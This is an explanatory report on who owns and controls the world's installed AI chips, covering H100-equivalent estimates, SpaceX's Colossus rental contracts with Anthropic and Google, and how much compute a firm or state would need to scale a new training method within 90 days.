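# Which firms and states hold surplus AI compute and could scale a new method quickly

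## The installed stock of AI chips and the argument about it

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Firms and governments bought these chips in very large numbers between 2023 and 2025, mostly to scale up methods they already had, but the chips can run other methods too. If a research group found a much better way to train a model tomorrow, which firms and states could run it at full scale by spring, using only hardware already installed in data centres?

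Who holds AI chips matters because progress in AI has depended heavily on compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. A developer with a better method but few chips can demonstrate it on a small model, and then needs more chips to scale it up.

### Chips, training runs and units

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of what a neural network requires. Nvidia's chips, known as GPUs, supply over 60 per cent of the world total, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates AI hardware from company accounts, satellite images and analysts' reports. Google and Amazon have their own chips, the TPU and Trainium respectively. AMD and Huawei sell chips that compete with Nvidia's.

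A cluster is a group of chips on a network fast enough for them to work on one job. In a training run, a cluster adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and each update makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Developers use inference to serve customers, but reinforcement learning also requires a great deal of it to generate the model's attempts.

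Labs run research, training and inference on the same fleets. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training, taken together, and inference for its products. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

The basic unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the reference figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

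$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{fraction of peak achieved} \times \text{seconds}$$

At a third of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, roughly the size of the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

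H100e is based on chips' rated specifications, and it fits some jobs better than others. A model processes a prompt all at once but produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each step of output. Memory speed then limits how fast the model can respond, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of this process to 111 benchmark runs on Nvidia hardware, and estimated that the chips reached about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory bandwidth. The gap between rated compute and inference capacity also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agentic inference (the long, many-step jobs that coding agents do) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e is therefore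 a decent guide to who could repeat a big pretraining run, but a rougher guide to who could scale a method that relies mostly on reinforcement learning.

Compute is also measured in gigawatts because electricity limits the size of a site, and because some companies disclose their power capacity but not their chip counts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, so a one-gigawatt site could hold about 700,000 H100s. Newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 103,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents. That is about 500,000 per gigawatt in 2023, presumably because many of the chips were older, and 900,000 in 2025.

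The amount of compute a site gets from its power also depends on the type of chip. Colossus 2, the Memphis site of SpaceXAI (the former xAI), holds 1.475 million H100e on 1,246 megawatts before cooling, according to Epoch AI. The Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, holds 818,000 on 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 therefore has about 50% more compute per watt. When a company announces a "gigawatt campus", its compute remains highly uncertain until the type of chip is known.

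The largest data centre that Epoch AI had identified in August 2024 held about 80,000 H100e, and the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre whether or not a network joins them, so a site's total is an upper limit on what one training job could use there.

### How large the stock is

Chip designers had sold about 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023, according to the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The true figure is somewhat higher because the series for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024. About 1.3 million of the 1.6 million were sold in 2023, as Nvidia's sales of the H100 family rose from about 57,000 chips in the first quarter to 422,000 in the fourth.

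Two years later the total was around 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock tripled in 2025, which implies a little under 7 million at the end of 2024. It grew about twelvefold over the two years, and roughly two thirds of the computing power in place at the end of 2025 had been added that year.

Some of the chips that had been sold were not yet running. A chip counts as sold when its designer books the revenue, but it may still have to be built into a server, shipped, and held until a building is ready. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by the end of that year it said a matter of weeks. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if the typical delay from sale to operation is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two.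 The extra quarter makes such a difference because sales were growing so quickly. The gap of four million H100e is more than twice everything sold up to the end of 2023.

These numbers are estimates from indirect evidence, and their quality varies by company. You, Somala and Edelman (2025) describe their methods in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. For Nvidia and AMD, they divide reported revenue by estimated prices. For Google, they work backwards from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs. The Amazon estimate is the least reliable. They identified about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two large campuses, judged that these were about half of all Trainium2 chips in use, and arrived at a total of 2.5 million. They based the "about half" judgment on a handful of analyst remarks and one line in an earnings report.

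Most of the 90 per cent intervals in the database have an upper bound about twice the lower bound. The estimates also don't subtract retired chips, but Epoch AI expects the effect to be small because so much of the stock is new. These uncertainties are too small to turn 20 million into 2 million, but they weaken any claim that depends on the difference between 12 and 16 million.

The build-out has continued since, but its growth has slowed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold over 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are hints of a further slowdown, which may only be a lull between chip generations. Even so, Broadcom shipped TPUs amounting to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, more than the total for all AI chips sold worldwide up to the end of 2023.

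### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when far more computing power is installed than the best current methods can use well, so a better method would cause a sudden jump in capability. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in 2012, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Writers on AI-safety forums discussed it at length.

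The argument was roughly that hardware improves every year, whether or not anyone knows how to build a general intelligence. If the software turned out to be the hard part and arrived late, the machines to run it would already be cheap and plentiful, and its makers could start a huge number of copies at once. Had the software come early, slow and expensive hardware would have forced a gradual start.

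Forum writers liked to cite an example from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving one benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is good evidence that better algorithms can contribute more than better hardware, but the gain took fifteen years, so it is poor evidence for a sudden jump.

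A later forum calculation used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. If one H100 generates 2,000 tokens per second and each running copy of the model needs 40, the same cluster could run about 1.2 million copies at once. Critics answered that each copy also needs memory for its own working context, and that with much larger models the cluster would run out of memory long before it ran out of processing capacity.

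All of this concerns running a finished system, but the more recent worry is about training one. For training, the overhang is the chips a developer could use for a sprint, which means scaling a new method up to a frontier-size training run within months, without waiting for construction. A breakthrough here means a method that gives much more capability for the same compute, or that makes additional compute useful again after returns have faded.

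The idea gained force in late 2024 because of that second possibility. Press reports that November described disappointing returns from larger pretraining runs at several leading labs. In December Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference of researchers that pretraining as they knew it would end. If he was right, existing chip orders would keep enlarging the stock while pretraining, its best-known use, lost value. Owners would readily switch their expensive hardware to a better method. Whoever found that method would then have a stock to draw on many times larger than the one developers had used to build the previous generation of models.

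The expected stall did not happen. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capability index and set a new record on its mathematics component. Demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, by Epoch AI's rough proxies, while the capacity to produce them has been growing about 3.4-fold a year. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

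Most of the chips that a firm or state would want for scaling a new method quickly are already in use, and much of that use earns money. The idea that these chips sit idle is therefore out of date, if it was ever accurate. Any surplus that exists now depends on how much of the present work the chips' owners or renters would interrupt, and on what they would lose by doing so.

### The argument in six premises

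People who worry about dispersed compute seldom write their argument out in full. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. The installed stock of AI chips is large compared with what one frontier training run needs.
2. Many independent parties control parts of it.
3. Each of these parties could free enough chips quickly.
4. Each could learn the new method soon after its discovery. Many parties could therefore sprint.
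5. More sprinters make a race to advanced AI more dangerous.
6. Public oversight works more slowly than a sprint.

The first premise looks sound. Even on the low estimate of 12 million H100e in operation, a run on 100,000 of them would occupy less than one per cent of the stock. But Epoch AI notes that the compute used in frontier language-model training runs has been growing four to five times a year, while the stock has roughly tripled each year. On those trends, fewer frontier-size runs would fit into the stock at once each year.

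The second claim is less secure than "many" implies, because five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). They rent much of it out, which may give more parties control or only add to the people whose consent is needed to scale a new method quickly.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 also have to hold for the same party. A cloud company may own many chips but have promised nearly all of them to customers, and a government may be able to commandeer a cluster but have nobody available who understands the method. Suppose we listed the parties with chips, those with spare chips, and those with the necessary researchers. Quoting the longest list would badly overstate the number of possible sprinters, which can be no larger than the shortest list and is smaller still if the lists barely overlap.

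Premise 5 is about how rivals behave, so counting chips can't establish it. Someone could accept the first four premises and still think several sprinters are safer than one, because no single winner could then dictate terms to the rest. Premise 6 doesn't require several sprinters. If a regulator takes a year to learn of a three-month training run, even a single sprinter can finish the run before the regulator knows about it.

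## Who controls a chip, and when it is surplus

An AI chip can have an owner, a tenant who rents it, and one or more governments with legal power over the owner, the tenant or the site. At the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, Amazon owns the chips, Anthropic runs its models on them, and both companies are subject to American law. Which firms and states "have" the compute depends heavily on whether "have" means owning it, renting it or holding legal power over it.

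### Owners, tenants and governments

Five American companies, known as the hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI compute: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their share rose from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025. It left out the first quarter of 2026 because its data for that quarter were not yet final.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it divides its estimates of chip sales among owners. It assigns every TPU to Google, every Trainium chip to Amazon and every Huawei chip to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, because Nvidia tells investors only that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, then checks the split against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts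 had put Meta at about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed flat in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its capital budget on Nvidia, even though it was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent.

On these estimates, the five companies accounted for a little over 55 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the most recent year. Their share of all compute is higher, at 71 per cent, largely because of the TPUs and Trainium chips, and because Epoch AI treats Google and Amazon as the owners of every chip they design. That assumption is getting weaker, because Epoch AI expects Broadcom to sell TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic's confidential share prospectus listed about $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related equipment leases, according to CNA's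 *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story from September 2026. If much of the new TPU supply goes to Anthropic this way, the hyperscalers' share could fall even if they keep building at the same pace.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "owner" fairly loosely. It lists chips under a technology company even when outside investors hold part of them through a joint venture, or when the chips are collateral for a loan. Its estimates for China leave out smuggled chips, and it puts a significant minority of the world's compute in an "Other" category that Epoch AI can't fully break down.

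The list of users differs from the list of owners because OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they run. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e, which is 20 to 30 per cent of the operational stock, depending on how long chips take to install. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total, and Epoch AI guesses that their labs used roughly half of that, adding another 15 per cent. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add as much as 5 per cent. These shares total between 35 and 50 per cent, so the labs may have used close to half.

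Epoch AI calls these figures more tentative than its usual work, and the evidence behind them is uneven. For OpenAI, an estimate based on the power capacity it disclosed is close to a second one based on its reported cloud bill. One of the main sources for Anthropic's figure is an internal memo from OpenAI, its competitor. The guess for Google relies on the company's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and the guess for Meta relies on outside estimates of how much compute its recommendation algorithms use. Epoch AI has not tried to itemise the half or more of the stock that these labs don't use, but it suggests the users include smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and systems for recommendations, images and biology.

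The lists of compute owners and compute users put different firms at the top. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI can't tell whether Google's lab, DeepMind, had more available to it than OpenAI did. Oracle is one of the five largest owners but barely appears on a list of users, because it mainly rents its chips out. Some chips are rented out twice, since Microsoft rents compute from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers.

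The United States would rank first among governments by a wide margin, because the five largest owners and the five best-equipped labs are all American. But American companies also build data centres abroad, where the host government has power over the building and its electricity supply. Epoch AI's ownership data don't show where chips are, so national totals are harder to establish than company totals. The chips listed under China are the ones designers sold to companies based there. The Chinese state doesn't necessarily own them, and what it could order those companies to do is a separate legal question.

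### A 90-day test of control

A sprint depends on who can decide, within 90 days, what the chips run. That is about the length of the example training run in the previous section, and it is also the notice period in several of the largest rental contracts.

An owner that runs its own chips easily passes the test. An owner that has leased out its chips for seven years with no right to end the lease fails, but the tenant passes if the contract lets it choose its own work. A government passes only if it has a legal power it can use that quickly.

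Surplus compute is the part of the compute a holder controls that it could move to a new training effort within about three months at a loss it would accept. The acceptable loss depends on how good the new method is. A company might refuse to turn away a single paying customer for a method that is 10 per cent better, but turn away half of them for one that is ten times better. A holder therefore has no fixed amount of surplus. It could move some compute with little loss, but the loss per chip would rise as it moved more.

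Idle compute is the easiest to redirect. It includes chips still waiting for a building or a power connection, although these can help scale a method quickly only if the site is ready in time. It also includes installed chips without enough work. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis used less than half of its capacity during 2025, before SpaceX took over xAI, according to a New York Times investigation that IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* summarises.

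A second figure for Colossus is easy to confuse with that one. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* cites a report by The Information that the chips achieved about 11 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed, against 40 per cent at competing labs. A chip can be busy all day and still achieve 11 per cent because it spends most of the time waiting for data or for other chips. Nobody could give the remaining 89 per cent to another project, but an operator with better software and networking could get more out of the same chips. At 40 per cent, they would do between three and four times as much training.

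Chips also count as surplus if their holder could drop the work they are doing. Anthropic, for example, runs all its compute as a single pool. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the prospectus that at least 66 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27 per cent to serving customers.

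Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in that half-year and spent $2.4 billion on the compute that served its customers, or nearly seven dollars of revenue per dollar of compute. Taking chips away from customers would therefore be very expensive, while taking them from research would lose no revenue that month. Using research chips would delay the next model, but a lab that had just found a much better method would probably want to redesign that model anyway. Research compute is likely to be a frontier lab's largest reserve, and the lab already has the staff and software to use it.

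The remaining option is for a landlord to take chips back from a tenant. How many it can recover, and when, depends on the contract. SpaceX's contracts are the best documented.

### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's pre-IPO filing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Until then, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. Three months after the acquisition, SpaceX rented much of that compute to a competitor.

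Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of capacity, and part of Colossus 2. According to the SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026), the price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX also said in the filing that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

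Google next agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). By October 2026 the start-up Reflection AI was also renting from SpaceX, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026).

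Anthropic's possible spending with SpaceX through 2029 rose from $84.5 billion in a September draft of its prospectus to $120.5 billion in the version it filed on 26 October. The monthly payment should reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), the agreements now have initial periods, ending in January and March 2027, in which neither side can cancel. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice.

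These totals are upper limits. The headline values of SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google came to about $75 billion, but its accounts show $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The smaller figure presumably covers only what the customers were committed to at the start and could not cancel.

Anthropic's contracts with other suppliers are much harder to leave.

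| Tenant and supplier | Value and term | Terms of exit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google, from SpaceX | $920 million a month, October 2026 to June 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side after 31 December 2026 |
| Anthropic, from Google | At least $111.1 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
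| Anthropic, from Amazon | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Anthropic, from Microsoft | $31.4 billion, November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Microsoft fails to repair |

The table combines reports by Infobae and CNA with the terms of the Google deal in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*. The entries for Google and Amazon as suppliers mostly describe what Anthropic owes them, so they are weaker evidence of what the two companies owe in return. Anthropic warns investors that a supplier could curtail, reprice or terminate its compute.

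### Why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1

One explanation is that Colossus 1 was badly suited to training. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a June 2026 Bloomberg report that SpaceX had tried to join it to two other campuses more than ten miles away and had run into delays on the network between them. An ageing network and a mix of chips made the problem worse. Colossus 1 contains Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations and some older hardware, while the newer sites use Blackwell chips more uniformly.

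Mixing chip types slows training because all the chips must finish their parts of an update to the model and exchange results before any can start the next step. The whole cluster therefore runs at close to the speed of its slowest chips. Mixing matters less for inference because an operator can send each request to a separate small group of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1 mainly to relax the usage limits on its products, an inference use that fits this explanation.

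The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Bloomberg's account covers three campuses working as one cluster, so it doesn't show that Colossus 1 would be useless for a smaller run using only its matching chips. It also can't explain why SpaceX rented out part of Colossus 2, which has newer and more uniform hardware. Weak demand must have contributed. Downloads of the Grok app fell from over 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April, according to Bug.hr, although a controversy over sexualised images had inflated the January figure.

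The New York Times added evidence of a commercial motive on 23 November. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, reportedly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August 2026. He also told staff that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark scores, and that anyone who wasted GPUs could lose their job. SpaceX then ended or cut back several of its own AI projects, and in November it disbanded the 60-person team behind its image and video generator.

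The size of the surplus depends a good deal on which explanation is right. If SpaceX simply had too little work, the chips would be as good for a sprint as any others. If the hardware suits inference much better than training, the figure of 220,000 GPUs overstates what Colossus 1 could add to a large pretraining run. A method that relied on reinforcement learning would be less affected, because it needs a lot of inference.

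### Landlord or tenant

By the 90-day test, Anthropic and Google controlled the chips they rented from SpaceX. Suppose a much better training method had appeared at the end of November 2026. Anthropic could have started rearranging its work on the rented chips at once. SpaceX would have had to wait for the first initial period to end in January and then give 90 days' notice, so it would have got the first chips back from Anthropic in late April, about five months after the method appeared. It could have offered Anthropic money to leave early, but Anthropic would have had little reason to accept. The chips rented to Google would have come back at the end of March at the earliest.

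SpaceX had a stronger position when it signed the first deal. In its May filing, it mentioned only the 90 days' notice, with no initial period. It later accepted a fixed term, while the payments more than doubled. Once the initial periods end, SpaceX will again be just inside the 90-day limit, but the tenant keeps the chips during the notice period. If both companies knew the method, Anthropic could finish a three-month training run on SpaceX's chips before returning them.

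A recall would also be expensive for SpaceX. One customer supplied 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That is about $5 billion, more than SpaceX's net profit of $4.4 billion, and the payments were still rising. Other tenants would also notice if SpaceX took back a customer's chips as soon as they became valuable.

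SpaceX might also struggle to use the chips it got back. More than 50 researchers and engineers left between February and late May 2026, including some from the teams that build infrastructure for new frontier models, according to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. SpaceX could hire replacements, but perhaps not within 90 days.

A recall is still possible. Musk was due to hold about 82 per cent of SpaceX's votes after the share sale, so he could give up the revenue without persuading many other people. He wrote in May that SpaceX might need the capacity back at some point. In November an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts circulated online. According to it, the contract would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, and a week later he said Anthropic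 might want another 10 gigawatts. Reportedly, neither company had given notice.

New chips may also be an easier source of compute for SpaceX than a recall. Its capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts to 1.7 gigawatts in the year to 30 September 2026, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. The company expects about 3 gigawatts by the end of the year. If SpaceX found a better method itself, it could use that method on new chips before promising them to anyone.

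For now, the surplus belongs mainly to the tenant, and the landlord would need three to five months to reclaim it. An estimate of how many parties could sprint should count these chips only once. Counting Colossus 1 for both SpaceX, which owns the site, and Anthropic, which runs it, would turn one possible sprint into two.

### Meta's option to sell compute

Meta might also rent out compute. In May 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that Meta could sell cloud computing if it had more data-centre capacity than it needed. The company planned capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion that year, mostly on AI data centres, while its AI products had made little progress.

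Zuckerberg described an option Meta would have if it overbuilt, not a contract with a customer. At the time, Meta seemed to have too little compute rather than too much. Since late 2025 it had signed large deals to rent capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, in addition to the chips it owned. Meta also had no cloud division, although SpaceX's example suggests that a company doesn't need one if it leases whole sites to a few very large customers.

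The remark matters more as evidence about incentives. If Meta can count on renting out whatever it doesn't use, building too much is less risky, so it can build more. The excess would then go to tenants, and how soon Meta could get it back would depend on the notice period it agreed to. A short notice period would let Meta take the chips back in time for a sprint of its own, but tenants would presumably pay less for compute they might lose.

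### The case that there is no surplus

Prices suggest that there is no compute to spare. Epoch AI blames OpenAI and Anthropic for much of the tight supply and for the 30 per cent rise in GPU rental prices. Anthropic may have paid well over the market rate for Colossus. The original price of $15 billion a year was more than Anthropic had spent on all its compute in 2025. *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, a note by the stockbroker Hargreaves Lansdown, reports that in October SpaceX still expected rental prices to keep rising. The stockbroker also expects compute to stay scarce in the short term.

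Anthropic, which rents compute, states in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute it has available. It has a motive to stress this, because it is asking investors to accept enormous commitments to its suppliers. But the claim fits its behaviour. It had imposed usage limits even on paying customers, and it rented a whole data centre from a competitor to loosen them.

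This is good evidence against a large stock of idle chips that any newcomer could rent at short notice, but much weaker evidence against the kind of surplus that matters for a sprint, which is chips their holders would move to a much better training method. High prices show that every chip is in demand, but a holder may still value such a method more than the chip's present use. Anthropic was turning away demand in the same half-year in which about two thirds of its compute spending went to research, training and internal use. It could have served more customers with those chips but chose to develop new models instead.

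The scarcer compute is, the more the early scaling of a new method favours those who already control a large fleet. A lab with a large research fleet can reassign its own chips without buying anything. A government or smaller company that learned of the method would have to outbid existing tenants, some of whom have contracts running into the 2030s.

### Where spare chips go

In the SpaceX case, compute moved from a company with weaker models to companies with stronger ones. Mike Nicolls, the president of SpaceX's AI division, told employees in November that they were falling behind Anthropic, which was by then running its models on SpaceX's chips. Anthropic had more customers than it could serve, while Grok was losing users, so SpaceX earned much more from renting out a GPU than from using it for Grok.

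Other deals fit this pattern less well. Google has rented compute to Meta despite having had stronger models, and SpaceX rents to Reflection AI, a much smaller developer than SpaceX's other two tenants. Chips seem to go to whoever can pay the most for them. A leading lab can often pay the most because its models earn so much, but Meta can pay with advertising revenue and a start-up can pay with investors' money.

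Compute use seems likely to become more concentrated. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and grow their holdings a third faster than the world total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive calculation, and production limits or a fall in revenue could easily prevent such growth. But it shows how two companies renting chips could decide what most of the world's AI chips run, even if ownership stays spread over many companies.

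If a chip owner discovered the new method, it would have a better use for its chips than renting them out, and the 90-day clauses would let it take them back. If Anthropic made the discovery, it could start at once on the chips it rents from SpaceX, but it would have to plan for losing them about three months after SpaceX found out.

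## How much compute and time a sprint needs

A sprint ends in one large training run, and the size of that run decides who can attempt it. The formula in the first section gives a run's total FLOP. Rearranged, it gives the number of chips the run needs:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{total FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{seconds}}$$

An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, half its speed on the less precise 8-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one H100 performs

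$$10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Published estimate of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | GPT-4 (2023), 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | Claude Opus 4 (2025), 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | GPT-6 Astra (2026), nearly 10²⁷ |
| 10²⁸ | 3.2 million | None |

The estimates in the last column vary in quality. Epoch AI calculated the GPT-4 figure from the hardware and the length of training, but it labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. For some other models, it inferred training compute from benchmark scores. On models whose compute it already knew, that method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

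The largest training run in Epoch AI's records in September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 160,000 H100s running for 90 days. GPT-6 Astra was probably larger. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts the figure at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, but notes that this is an estimate because the big AI companies don't publish such details.

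Reports about the hardware allow a rough check of the published figure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run lasted 90 to 120 days at a site in Abilene, Texas. The GPUs were Nvidia Blackwells, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, 100,000 of them would perform between 8 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. This fits the published figure, though that estimate may be based on the same hardware reports. If OpenAI trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, the total could be close to twice as high.

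A frontier-size training run in late 2026 uses around 10²⁷ FLOP. Runs a tenth of that size are becoming common. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

The chip counts depend heavily on the assumptions. A 10²⁷ FLOP run needs 320,000 H100s for 90 days, 160,000 for 180 days, or nearly a million for 30 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve the number if the chips reached the same share of their peak. At the 11 per cent of peak reported for xAI's Colossus, the 90-day run would need almost 1.2 million.

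At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e, by Epoch AI's median estimates, and SpaceXAI, which used the least of the five leading labs, about 615,000. A 10²⁷ FLOP run lasting 90 days would have taken 18 per cent of OpenAI's compute and just over half of SpaceXAI's. A 10²⁸ FLOP run in the same time would have needed more compute than any of the five had, and more than half of their combined total.

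### Methods that need less compute

A breakthrough might let developers reach a given capability with less compute, as smaller advances routinely do. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance has fallen about threefold a year, and notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched Meta's Llama 3 405B with roughly a tenth of the compute of comparable models. A tenfold gain from a single breakthrough would therefore equal about two years of normal progress.

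*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two consequences of gains in compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the same spending buys higher performance, which benefits the largest developers too.

In a longer version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) wrote this as a pair of functions. A developer invests $i$ dollars, the hardware turns the money into a compute budget $b$, and the algorithms turn the budget into performance $p$:

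$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Over several years both functions improve, as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. In a sprint only $f_a$ changes. The chips are already installed, so $b$ is fixed by how many the holder can free and for how long.

Suppose a new method makes training ten times as efficient at every scale. A holder with 32,000 H100s, which could previously do a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days, can now match what used to take 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the old frontier. A holder with 3,200 H100s moves up from about GPT-4's scale to the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A lab that uses 320,000 H100s reaches the equivalent of 10²⁸ FLOP under the old method, which nobody had reached before. That lab still has ten times as much compute as the holder with 32,000 H100s, even though the smaller holder has caught up with the lab's old position.

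The number of firms and states that could sprint therefore depends on how much compute the target capability needs. If a dangerous capability would have needed 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP under the old method, reaching it in 90 days would have taken 1.6 million H100s, nearly all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. After the tenfold gain, it would take 160,000, which each of the five leading labs could have provided. If the capability had needed 10²⁹ FLOP under the old method, none of them could have reached it in 90 days even with the gain.

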